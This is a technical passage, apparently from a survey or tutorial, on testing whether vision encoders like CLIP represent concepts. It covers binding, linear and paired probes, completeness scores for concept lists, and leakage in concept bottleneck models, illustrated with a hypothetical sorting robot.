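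The other test was a visual search. Every image contained green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere, which added no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while caption matching and a randomly initialised encoder performed at chance.

### Why matching fails when both vectors carry the answer

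An image vector and a text vector can both contain the binding without their dot product reflecting it. Suppose the image encoder uses its first activation to show the cube's colour, giving (1, 0) for red and (−1, 0) for blue, while the text encoder uses its second, giving (0, 1) for red and (0, −1) for blue. A probe on either encoder's vectors can always identify the colour, but the dot product of any image vector with any text vector is 0, so it can't distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. If the two activations in each text vector are swapped, matching pairs have a dot product of 1 and mismatched pairs have −1.

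Koishigarina and colleagues tried this kind of repair on the real model. They left CLIP frozen and trained one matrix, A, to transform the text vectors before matching:

score = f_image(x) · A f_text(t)

The matrix was trained to score captions with swapped properties lower than the correct ones. It has about 590,000 weights, compared with 428 million in CLIP. On test combinations, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on CLEVR, from 0.53 to 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The gain was smaller on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, where a smaller CLIP model's score on swapped captions rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The repaired model also became slightly worse at classifying single objects.

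A system that lists candidates by matching images to written concepts has the same weakness. It could omit a concept that both encoders represent, and engineers could fix this with a matrix and some swapped captions instead of a new encoder.

### A proof that CLIP's geometry rules this out

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that no space like CLIP's, in which every image and text is a vector of length 1 and cosine similarity measures how well they match, can represent the basic content of images and also represent binding, spatial relationships or negation correctly. For binding, the argument has three steps:

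1. An image of a car and a ball should be similar to images of each object alone and dissimilar to everything else. Kang and colleagues find the vector that best meets this demand, and it points in the direction of the sum of the car vector and the ball vector.
2. A red car should still be close to other cars, but closer to the word "red" than a black car is. Its vector is therefore the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a multiple of the vector for "red".
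3. Adding the vectors for a red car and a black ball gives car + ball + red + black. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the two scenes have the same vector.

If the last step described the real CLIP, the scenes would form an exact minimal pair, and no method could recover the binding from CLIP's vectors. But Koishigarina and colleagues' probes recovered it almost perfectly. Kang and colleagues write that re-projecting CLIP's vectors would not help, but a single matrix largely repaired matching on the artificial images. The two papers directly disagree about binding, and the experiments are stronger evidence about what CLIP's vectors contain.

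The proof's first step seems to be its weak point. The stated condition requires only that an image of a car and a ball be more similar to "car" and "ball" than to unrelated objects. The sum of the car and ball vectors meets this condition, but so do many nearby vectors. For example, let the car vector be (1, 0, 0), the ball vector (0, 1, 0), and the two scenes approximately (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) and (0.7, 0.7, −0.14). Both scenes have a similarity of 0.7 to each object and 0 to any object represented by other activations. Their similarity to each other is 0.96, but they differ in the third activation. Kang and colleagues report that random noise in the second step does not restore the binding, but a network could learn a consistent extra component like this one.

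The argument about negation is different because it concerns scores more than information. Kang and colleagues argue that the vector for "not a cat" should be the reverse of the vector for "cat", and likewise for dogs. They also require "not a cat" and "not a dog" to be more similar than "cat" and "dog", because most things are neither. But reversing two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged:

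(−cat) · (−dog) = cat · dog

so both demands cannot hold. This could be a real problem for a search engine that ranks images by similarity. It would be no problem at all for a linear probe, since a vector and its reverse are easy to separate.

The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both find that CLIP's ordinary similarity score handles binding badly, and both improve the results while leaving the encoders frozen. Kang and colleagues compared every image patch with every word and trained a small network on the grid of similarities. For one of the CLIP models, this raised accuracy from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of natural colours (chance is 50%) and from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relationships (chance is 25%). So the patch and word vectors carried information that the usual score did not use. Koishigarina and colleagues studied only binding in detail, so their results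 leave open how well CLIP's single image vector carries spatial relationships or negation.

### Vision-language models that leave information unused

Vision-language models can also leave information unused, as InternVL3.5 did with the truck's blinkers. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models' answers with answers read directly from the same frozen encoders. One task was to find which of four candidate points in a second image matched a marked point in the first. To read the answer directly, they picked the candidate whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point, which required no training. Of their six tasks, only judging depth needed a trained reader.

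These are the results for DINOv2, including the model's score when it received a blank image:

| Task | Direct reading | Vision-language model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Which object is closer? | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
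| Matching art styles | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

The model did little better with the image than without it, and sometimes worse. Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. The same direct readings generally still worked on the image vectors inside the language model, although some did much worse at the last layer. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the vision encoder, the language model and the projector between them separately, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model usually helped most, which is good evidence that it was the main bottleneck on these tasks.

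This conflicts with Tong and colleagues' view that the encoder is a major source of the errors, but the two groups asked different questions. Fu and colleagues showed that encoders carry the information needed for their six tasks, but not that CLIP carries every detail that distinguishes the CLIP-blind pairs. They also say that current encoders have real shortcomings and that people outperform them on 3D shapes. One could test whether CLIP's vectors carry a particular detail, such as which way a dog faces, by fitting a probe for it and testing the probe on new pairs.

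Other studies help explain why the information goes unused. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model can refine the visual information it receives. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that these models do best when they can connect what is in the image to a clear word. The models may have done so badly on the matching tasks because a matching point on a wall has no name. The sorting robot might do better, since it is looking for something with a name, a "blade".

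A correct answer from the whole model doesn't reliably show what the encoder represents either. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models built on CLIP, so that the image vectors contained less context. The language model could largely make up for the loss. Testing the encoder's vectors directly is therefore a better way to find out what information they contain.

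### A paired test for sharpness

The robot's engineers can combine minimal pairs with a linear reading in five steps:

1. Photograph each item sharp and blunt from the same position. For half the items, start with a sharp edge and grind it flat. For the rest, start with a blunt edge and sharpen it. Otherwise every "blunt" photograph would be the later one, and a change in the light could give away the answer.
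2. Take a second photograph of each item without changing anything, to measure how much the vector varies by itself.
3. Ask people to say which photograph in each pair shows the sharp edge. Leave out pairs in which nobody can tell.
4. Set aside some items for testing. For each remaining item, subtract the blunt vector from the sharp one, then average these differences to get a direction.
5. For each test item, calculate the same difference and take its dot product with the direction. The pair counts as correct if the result is positive. If the direction is unrelated to sharpness, about half the pairs will be correct.

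If the engineers edit the photographs digitally instead of altering the items, the direction may only detect signs of editing. They can check this by making a similar edit that leaves the edge unchanged. They should also confirm that the two images are otherwise alike. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) checked its pairs using CLIP similarity, which averaged 0.95, and two other image comparisons. It also confirmed in a human study that people could reliably see the differences. The engineers should not use the encoder they are testing to choose the pairs, because keeping only pairs with similar vectors would favour a finding of absence.

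Subtraction removes whatever the two photographs share, which makes the test sensitive. Suppose one activation is 6 for a sharp knife and 5 for a blunt one, 3 and 2 for scissors, and 0 and −1 for a piece of glass. Sharpening always adds 1, so the paired test ranks all three pairs correctly. But an ordinary probe, which scores one item at a time, would get an AUC of only 0.67 from this activation because, for example, a blunt knife scores higher than sharp scissors. The robot also handles one item at a time, so the engineers still need an ordinary probe after a successful paired test to find out whether the concept is usable on the belt.

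The test can fail even when the two vectors in every pair clearly differ. In the earlier invented encoder, an item is sharp when a × b is +1. Sharpening one item might change its vector from (+1, −1) to (+1, +1), and sharpening another might change its vector from (−1, +1) to (−1, −1). The differences, (0, 2) and (0, −2), average to zero. The repeat photographs from the second step help the engineers recognize such cases. If sharpening moves the vectors much further than retaking the photograph does, but in no consistent direction, the engineers should try a nonlinear probe. If sharpening moves the vectors no further than retaking does, the engineers have better evidence that the encoder lacks the concept.

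### How many pairs?

The engineers need some pairs to find the direction and others to test it. Suppose sharpening shifts the vector by a fixed amount, r times the standard deviation of the noise in each of d activations. With m pairs for finding the direction, the expected share of correct test pairs is roughly

Φ(r / √(1 + d/(m · r²)))

where Φ is the same normal probability as before. For a vector of 768 activations and r = 2:

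| Pairs used to find the direction | Test pairs correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 200 | 92% |
| No limit | 98% |

With only 10 pairs, most of the estimated direction is noise, even though the encoder represents the concept well. Real noise is rarely equal in every activation, so the engineers should also check whether the score still rises as they add pairs.

The number of test pairs depends on how accurate they expect the direction to be. These are the numbers needed for 80% power with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%:

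| True accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs needed | Correct pairs needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7 |
| 75% | 23 | 16 |
| 60% | about 158 | 90 |

With 23 test pairs, the engineers can also set a rule for absence before they look at the results. If the direction gets 16 or more pairs right, it does better than chance. If it gets 13 or fewer right, they can reject a true accuracy of 75% or higher, because a direction that accurate would score that low only about 4% of the time. If it gets 14 or 15 right, they need more pairs. The rule requires each pair to come from a different item.

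## How is the completeness of a concept list measured?

A probe tests one named concept. A completeness score tests a whole list, by measuring how well the listed concepts together predict the label. (Mueller and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for whether a network stores each concept in only a few features.)

### Recovering a model's accuracy from its concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined the score as

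completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

They split a trained network at one layer. The layers up to that point are the encoder, and the later layers turn the representation into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in the representation. They calculate the accuracy from the concepts as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the representation with each concept's direction, and set values below a threshold to zero. After rescaling, these are the concept scores. If the encoder produces a vector for each part of the input, do this for every part.
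2. Pass the concept scores to a small network, g, which turns them back into a full set of activations.
3. Pass those activations to the later layers of the original network and compare the prediction with the true label.
4. Train g, and nothing else, to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, g had two layers and 500 hidden units. They could have trained a new classifier directly on the concept scores, but they preferred to reuse the original model's later layers because this takes that model into account and requires less training.

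If g could be any function, reusing the later layers would make no difference. g could compute the label from the concept scores, then output activations that the later layers map to that label, so the accuracy would be that of the best possible classifier on the concept scores. The later layers matter in practice because g is small and has limited training data. A poorly trained g lowers the accuracy, which makes a list look less complete than it is.

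Suppose half of the test items are dangerous, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and the sorting robot's classifier is right 95% of the time. The best g that uses only the scores for "red", "metal" and "large" is right 86% of the time. The completeness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.8, so the list recovers 80% of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Yeh and colleagues set chance to the accuracy of random predictions, so that a useless list scores zero. But if 80% of items are harmless, an empty list could score (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.67, because g can always predict "harmless". The engineers should instead set chance to the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, or test on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless items. The score can also exceed 1 if g learns to correct some of the classifier's mistakes.

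Yeh and colleagues also searched for lists with high completeness. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, they found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, the four concepts give an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8%. The excerpts closest to one concept contained words such as "worst" and "awful", and those closest to another contained "not" and "doesn't". A third concept was harder to name, and seemed to involve discussing the plot without clear praise or criticism. A list can therefore be nearly complete even if a person would struggle to say what some of its concepts mean.

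### The exclusive-or example

A list that is missing only one concept can have the same completeness score as an empty list. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, the label depends on m independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time. The label is their exclusive-or, which is "yes" when an odd number of them are true. All m concepts together determine the label, but someone who knows only m − 1 of them can do no better than guess, because the remaining concept decides the label and is equally likely to be true or false. Leaving out one concept therefore lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the completeness from 1 to 0.

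The example is artificial, but the colour of a disc in Othello depends in the same way on whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is.

If the engineers checked each of the m concepts separately for an association with the label, they would find none and might discard them all. Building the list one concept at a time would not help, because the score stays at zero until the list contains all m. The engineers also can't tell from a score of zero how many concepts are missing, since a list with nine of ten needed concepts scores the same as a list with none. They therefore need to test concepts in combination, at least when they have reason to think the label depends on how concepts interact.

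### Sharing the score among concepts

ConceptSHAP, also by Yeh and colleagues, divides a list's completeness among its members. It is a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For each concept, it averages the increase in completeness when that concept joins, over every order in which someone could assemble the list. If η(S) is the completeness of a subset S, concept i receives

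sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. In the exclusive-or example, a concept raises the score only when it joins last, which happens in one order out of m. Each concept therefore receives 1/m, whereas testing it alone would give it zero.

The shares should add up to the completeness of the whole list, but the published shares for the film reviews (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97. The calculation also takes much more computing as the list grows. A list of 53 concepts, the number Yeh and colleagues found for a classifier of animal photographs, has about nine million billion subsets, so one would have to estimate the shares from a sample of subsets.

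A concept's share depends on which other concepts are on the list. In the robot's training set, "red" alone has a completeness of 1, so its share is 1. If the engineers add "sharp", which is also enough by itself, each concept receives a share of one half, even though the encoder and the data have not changed.

### A closed form for yes-or-no concepts

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, nobody needs to train g. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, write the concept c and the model's prediction h as +1 or −1, and prove that the best accuracy from the concept is

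½ + ½ · ( |E[h | c = +1]| · P(c = +1) + |E[h | c = −1]| · P(c = −1) )

E[h | c = +1] is the average prediction for items that have the concept. If the model calls 90% of red items dangerous, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Someone who knows only that an item is red should guess "dangerous" and will match the model (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the time. The formula averages this figure over items with and without the concept.

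Suppose 30% of items are red, and the model labels 90% of the red items and 20% of the others as dangerous. If "dangerous" counts as +1 and "not dangerous" as −1, the average label is 0.8 for red items and −0.6 for the others. The best accuracy in predicting the model's label from redness alone is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.83.

Feng and colleagues use the model's own predictions as the labels, because they want to explain the model whether or not it is right. The robot's engineers want to know what the robot was meant to learn from the labels, so they should use labels that people gave. Otherwise, if the robot sorted by colour, the list "red" would get a perfect score even on the items it sorted wrongly.

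The same reasoning works for several yes-or-no concepts. For each combination of values, the guess is the most common label among items with that combination. But 20 concepts have more than a million combinations, so almost every item in a small dataset could have its own combination, and the guesses would be right only because they repeat the items' labels. The engineers should choose the guesses on one set of items and score them on another.

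Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. They contrast it with TCAV, which measures how much a small move along a concept's direction changes a prediction. Under some assumptions, TCAV measures whether the concept is necessary, meaning that it is present whenever the model makes that prediction. Being a Persian cat, for example, is sufficient but not necessary for belonging to the cat family. Neither measure would reveal the robot's problem, because redness and sharpness are each necessary and sufficient for the label "dangerous" in the training set.

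### Training a classifier on true concept labels

Engineers can also test the concept list without the encoder, by training classifiers to predict the task label from people's concept labels. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) advise doing this with several classifiers, starting with a linear one, before building a concept bottleneck model. If even very complex classifiers cannot reach good accuracy, the list is probably incomplete for the task.

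The result estimates the best accuracy achievable from the true values of the listed concepts. Comparing it with Yeh and colleagues' score helps locate a fault. If the true values predict danger with 98% accuracy but the encoder's concept scores give only 70%, the list is adequate and the problem lies in how the encoder represents the concepts or how the system reads them.

A weak classifier can make a complete list look incomplete. Parisini and colleagues trained classifiers on the true values of full lists, and of lists from which they had removed many concepts. In a separate test, they changed the label so that it depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, then gave a linear classifier the full list. These are the accuracies, in percent:

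| Dataset | Full list | Concepts removed | Full list, linear classifier, non-linear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 100.0 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | 100.0 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| Simple 3D scenes (3dshapes) | 100.0 | 65.5 | 85.9 |
| Bird species | 100.0 | 83.6 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 99.9 | 84.0 | not tested |

In the first row, the linear classifier did worse with every concept available than the other classifier did with some removed. An engineer who saw only the 68.7% could easily look for a missing concept when the remedy was a better classifier. A low score, like a failed probe, can therefore result from either a missing concept or a weak classifier, so the engineers should try stronger classifiers before concluding that the list is incomplete. Exclusive-or is the extreme case, since a linear classifier trained on it in the usual way learns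 nothing even from a full list.

### How much the input adds to the concepts

Another measure asks how much the image would still reveal about the label to someone who already knew the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list complete when the conditional mutual information between the label Y and the input X, given the concepts C, is close to zero:

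I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X) ≈ 0

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label when the concepts are known, and H(Y | C, X) is the uncertainty that remains when the image is known too. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists usually fail this condition, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can identify in advance every concept a future task will need.

This measure can reveal gaps that accuracy misses. Suppose the listed concepts imply that an item has a 75% chance of being dangerous, and the image shows whether the chance is really 60% or 90%. The best guess is "dangerous" in every case, so the image doesn't improve accuracy, but it adds information about the risk.

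One can also express the result as a share of the available information. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an earlier score of this kind:

τ = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X) = 1 − I(Y; X | C) / I(Y; C, X)

It is 1 when the concepts hold everything that the image reveals about the label. To estimate it, researchers replace each uncertainty with the cross-entropy of a trained predictor. As with a probe, a weak predictor makes the uncertainty look too high. The effect on the completeness estimate depends on which predictor is weak. In this invented case, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with:

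| Predictors | Loss from concepts | Loss from concepts and image | Missing information | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ideal | 0.40 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.67 |
| Weak on concepts | 0.60 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.44 |
| Weak on images | 0.40 bits | 0.35 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.92 |

A weak concept predictor makes the list look less complete than it is. A weak image predictor is more dangerous because it makes the list look nearly complete when the image holds much more information. This second error seems likely when data are scarce, since images are harder to learn from than a short list of yes-or-no values. Estimating mutual information without training predictors can also give a misleading comparison. Parisini and colleagues warn that the usual estimators have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so comparing an estimate for a single concept value with one for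 a long vector is unsafe.

Like the other measures, τ depends on what the concepts could predict, not on what the model uses. Debot and Marra give the example of a model that receives the concepts along with one extra, unnamed number computed from the image. If the concepts are sufficient for the task, τ can be 1 even when the model ignores them and uses only the extra number.

### When the wrong list scores 1

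All these measures depend on the task and the data. In the robot's training set, an item is dangerous exactly when it is red, so a list containing only "red" predicts every label. The list's completeness is 1, a classifier trained on true colour labels is 100% accurate, and the image adds zero bits of information about the label. No measure of completeness on these data can reveal that "sharp" is missing. The lists "sharp" and "red and sharp" would also score 1.

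Suppose redness wrongly predicts sharpness for 20% of the items that later arrive on the belt, so a robot that sorts by redness is right 80% of the time. If half of all the later items are sharp, and the errors are split evenly between red blunt items and sharp items of other colours, the list's completeness, measured against the true labels, falls to (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

The engineers could miss even this drop if they used their own classifier's accuracy in the denominator. If the encoder carries redness but not sharpness, the classifier is also right on only 80% of the new items, and the completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 1, because the list and the classifier both lack sharpness. Yeh and colleagues mention a version of the score that measures how well concepts explain a dataset independently of any model, which in effect sets the accuracy in the denominator to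 100%. That version is better for detecting a gap in the encoder. For the same reason, the engineers should calculate the conditional information with the original image as X, not the encoder's representation of it.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, give a realistic example of how much a score can depend on correlations in the data. They call a subset of concepts sufficient if a model does at least as well on validation data as the full model when it treats all the other concepts as unknown and rebuilds them from learned relations such as "these two usually occur together". For photographs of birds labelled with 112 attributes, they found a sufficient subset for 166 of 200 species, averaging only 8.4 attributes. Given the true values of those attributes in test photographs, the model distinguished each species from the rest with an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies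 on the species and on all others) of 97.4%.

The model could do without the remaining hundred or so attributes because, in these photographs, they are largely predictable from the chosen few. It might need them for birds whose attributes occurred in different combinations. In an artificial dataset of login events, where the concepts were less redundant, all 12 were needed to serve every class.

Yeh and colleagues tested their search method on synthetic images that avoided this problem. Each of 15 shapes was present or absent independently, and the labels depended on only five of them. People who looked at the example images for each concept the method found identified all five relevant shapes, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.9 for other methods. This is good evidence that maximising completeness can find the right concepts when they vary independently. If a sixth shape had always appeared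 together with one of the five, a list with the sixth shape in place of that one would have scored just as well.

### Data that separate the candidates

To make the score informative again, the engineers need items on which the candidate concepts disagree, such as a red spoon or an unpainted blade. Each photograph needs a label that reflects what the engineers intend, because "red" and "sharp" lead to different predictions about the spoon, and only a label can show which is right.

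The proportion of such items matters as well. If half the items are sharp and the exceptions are again evenly divided, the list containing only "red" has these scores against the true labels:

| Items on which red and sharp disagree | Best accuracy from "red" | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

When 1% of the items are exceptions, the list looks almost perfect, although it fails on every blade that is not red. The engineers would need about 300 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of including at least one exception. In the last row, the test set contains only exceptions, so every red item is harmless and every other item is dangerous. This lets g learn the reversed rule, and "red" again predicts every label.

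The most informative set therefore has equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and sharpness. Suppose the engineers use 50 labelled items of each combination for fitting and another 50 for testing. A list containing only "red" should score about 0, while a list containing only "sharp" should score close to 1 if they use people's concept labels. If they use the encoder's concept scores instead and "sharp" also scores about 0, they have a reason to test the encoder for sharpness directly.

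## Why can a concept bottleneck model look complete when a concept is missing?

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor estimates how likely each listed concept is to be present, and a label predictor turns those estimates into a label. The model can be very accurate even when the list lacks a concept that the label depends on, because the estimates can carry information beyond the values of the concepts they are named for. This is called leakage, and because of it, engineers can't rely on low accuracy to alert them to a missing concept.

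### Building and training the model

Parisini and colleagues describe three ways to train a concept bottleneck model:

- **Independent.** The concept predictor learns from people's concept labels. The label predictor learns separately, from the true concept values.
- **Sequential.** The concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together by minimising λ × (concept loss) + (label loss). A large λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary classifier.

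Models also differ in what they pass to the label predictor. A hard model rounds each estimate to 0 or 1, and a soft model passes on the probability itself, such as 0.8. A concept embedding model, or CEM, computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It passes on their average, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. These vectors can carry much more information than whether the concept is present.

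### A probability that encodes a second concept

Suppose the sorting robot's engineers list only "metal", although danger depends only on sharpness. They jointly train a soft model on four equally common kinds of item, and it learns these probabilities:

| Item | Dangerous? | Predicted probability of "metal" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel knife | yes | 0.95 | metal |
| Steel spoon | no | 0.80 | metal |
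| Glass shard | yes | 0.20 | not metal |
| Plastic cup | no | 0.05 | not metal |

The rounded predictions of "metal" are right for every item, so the concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that outputs "dangerous" for predicted values above 0.9 or between 0.1 and 0.5 is also right for every item. Given the true values of "metal" instead, it would be only 50% accurate, because half the metal items and half the non-metal items are sharp.

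Joint training favors this code. The less extreme probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20, raise the concept loss to an average of about 0.2 bits, but the label loss falls from 1 bit to almost zero. This lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 5. Probabilities closer to 0 and 1, such as 0.999 for the knife and 0.99 for the spoon, would encode the same distinction with a much smaller concept loss, though the label predictor would have to respond to very small differences.

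Parisini and colleagues observed something similar in models trained on a task where the label was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ at 1, the predicted probability of the first concept already varied with the second concept and the label. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of that probability looked more like the label's than the first concept's.

Sharpness can leak into the "metal" score only if the concept predictor can detect sharpness. If it can detect redness but not sharpness, redness can leak instead, and accuracy on the robot's original training set will be just as high. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the list is complete or which unlisted concept is leaking.

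### Robots with unfamiliar feet

To study such failures, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which they knew which concept was missing. The task was to classify pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The answer depended on several features of the robot's body, including whether its feet were pointy or flat. The test pictures showed ten subtypes of feet, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures showed only six of them.

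One concept list contained the seven concepts in the true rule, including foot shape. The other contained the concepts that annotators would probably list after seeing the training pictures. This second list replaced foot shape with six entries, one for each subtype seen in training. It seems to cover foot shape perfectly on the training pictures, so a completeness score calculated on those pictures would not reveal the gap.

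In the test set, 40% of the robots had an unfamiliar foot subtype. All six foot entries are "no" for these robots, so a label predictor that works only from the list cannot tell pointy feet from flat ones. When every listed concept was corrected to its true value, the standard bottleneck model was right on 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest. With the full list, it was right on 91% and 93% of these groups, respectively, so unfamiliar feet caused little difficulty once the list could describe them.

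The researchers also tested three other designs. A probabilistic model represents each concept by a random vector, and an energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the researchers corrected the concepts of the robots whose predictions seemed likely to change:

| Model | Full list, before | Full list, after | List with gap, before | List with gap, after |
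|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic | 86.8 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based | 87.3 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

Before any correction, the CEM did about as well with the incomplete concept list as with the complete one. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that the incomplete list was missing nothing. An ordinary network with no concepts scored 88%, and none of the four models beat it with the incomplete list, even after corrections.

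Breaking the CEM's accuracy down by foot type would have revealed the problem. In four runs with the incomplete list, the CEM was right on about 90% of robots with familiar feet but only 71% to 83% of robots with unfamiliar feet. The engineers can make the same kind of comparison without naming the missing concept if they have labelled items of kinds not in the training set.

### A concept that the old labels do not teach a probe to read

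Skirzyński and colleagues then checked whether the CEM's vectors carried the missing foot shape. They fitted linear probes to the vectors for the six foot entries, to predict whether the feet were pointy. One probe learned from robots with unfamiliar feet and was scored by cross-validation on others of the same kind. Another learned from the training robots. Both were tested on robots with unfamiliar feet. The last two columns give the average difference that foot shape made to the model's score for "Glorp", in log-odds:

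| Run | Probe fitted to unfamiliar feet | Probe fitted to familiar feet | Effect of shape, familiar feet | Effect of shape, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 |

The vectors clearly encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but usually in a form that a probe fitted to familiar feet couldn't decode. The model's own label predictor showed a similar limitation. In three of the four runs, foot shape affected its output much less when the feet were unfamiliar.

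The score of nearly 100% may overstate how general the representation is. If the cross-validation split the robots at random, the same four subtypes appeared in both the fitting and test parts. The probe could then have learned to recognise each subtype separately, rather than what pointy feet have in common. Holding out a whole subtype during fitting would test this. Either way, the vectors contained the information, and someone who ran only the probe fitted to familiar feet could have wrongly reported that the concept was absent.

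Similarly, a sharpness probe fitted to knives and tins might fail on glass. The sorting robot's engineers should label some broken and unbroken glass, fit a second probe to it, and test that probe on kinds of glass left out of the fitting. If the second probe succeeds, the encoder represents whether glass is sharp, and the engineers need more varied labels, not a new encoder. Until they add those labels, a listing system fitted to knives and tins will still miss the sharpness of glass.

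Training on an incomplete list can also remove information. When the researchers retrained the energy-based model without the loss terms for the listed concepts, its accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on average, with gains of about 6 points on familiar feet and 11 on unfamiliar ones. This model uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label, and training on the incomplete list seems to have made that encoding less informative. This is another reason to repeat concept tests after training an encoder further.

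### Correcting concepts as a test

An intervention replaces a model's concept prediction with a value that someone supplies. People usually intervene to fix mistakes, but interventions can also reveal leakage. In the invented example, suppose a person confirms that the spoon is metal and sets its metal value to 1. The label predictor classifies any object with a value above 0.9 as "dangerous", so it now rejects the spoon. The person also confirms that the glass shard is not metal and sets its value to 0, so the robot lets the shard through. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though all the corrections were accurate.

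Parisini and colleagues describe how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the aggressiveness score also encodes information about spread, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to aggressiveness.

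They conclude that in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a fall in accuracy under intervention always means leakage, but the absence of a fall does not rule it out. However, a fall is evidence of leakage only if the corrections are right. In the cartoon-robot benchmark, a language model answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but it only guessed at whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Its corrections lowered the accuracy of the standard model with the full concept list from 84.5% to 83.6%. Corrections from a simulated expert with 80% accuracy on every concept raised it to 86.0%.

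The largest drop in accuracy was on real photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two models on 25 species of bird. One learned its concepts from human annotations, and the other was a label-free model, which used CLIP's image and text vectors to label the concepts automatically. Before any corrections, the label-free model was right 84.8% of the time and the annotation-trained model 39.6%. After the researchers corrected every concept, the label-free model fell to 44.5% and the annotation-trained model rose to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run, but the label-free model also lost accuracy under most corrections on images of skin lesions.

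Replacing a concept's score with its true value can change a prediction in two ways, by correcting the concept and by discarding any other information the score carried. To separate these effects, the researchers also replaced the scores with each model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This corrects nothing, so any loss must come from the discarded information. In the robot benchmark, the label-free model lost 11.3 percentage points on the affected robots with its own rounded answers and 14.7 with the true values, so most of the loss came from discarding that information.

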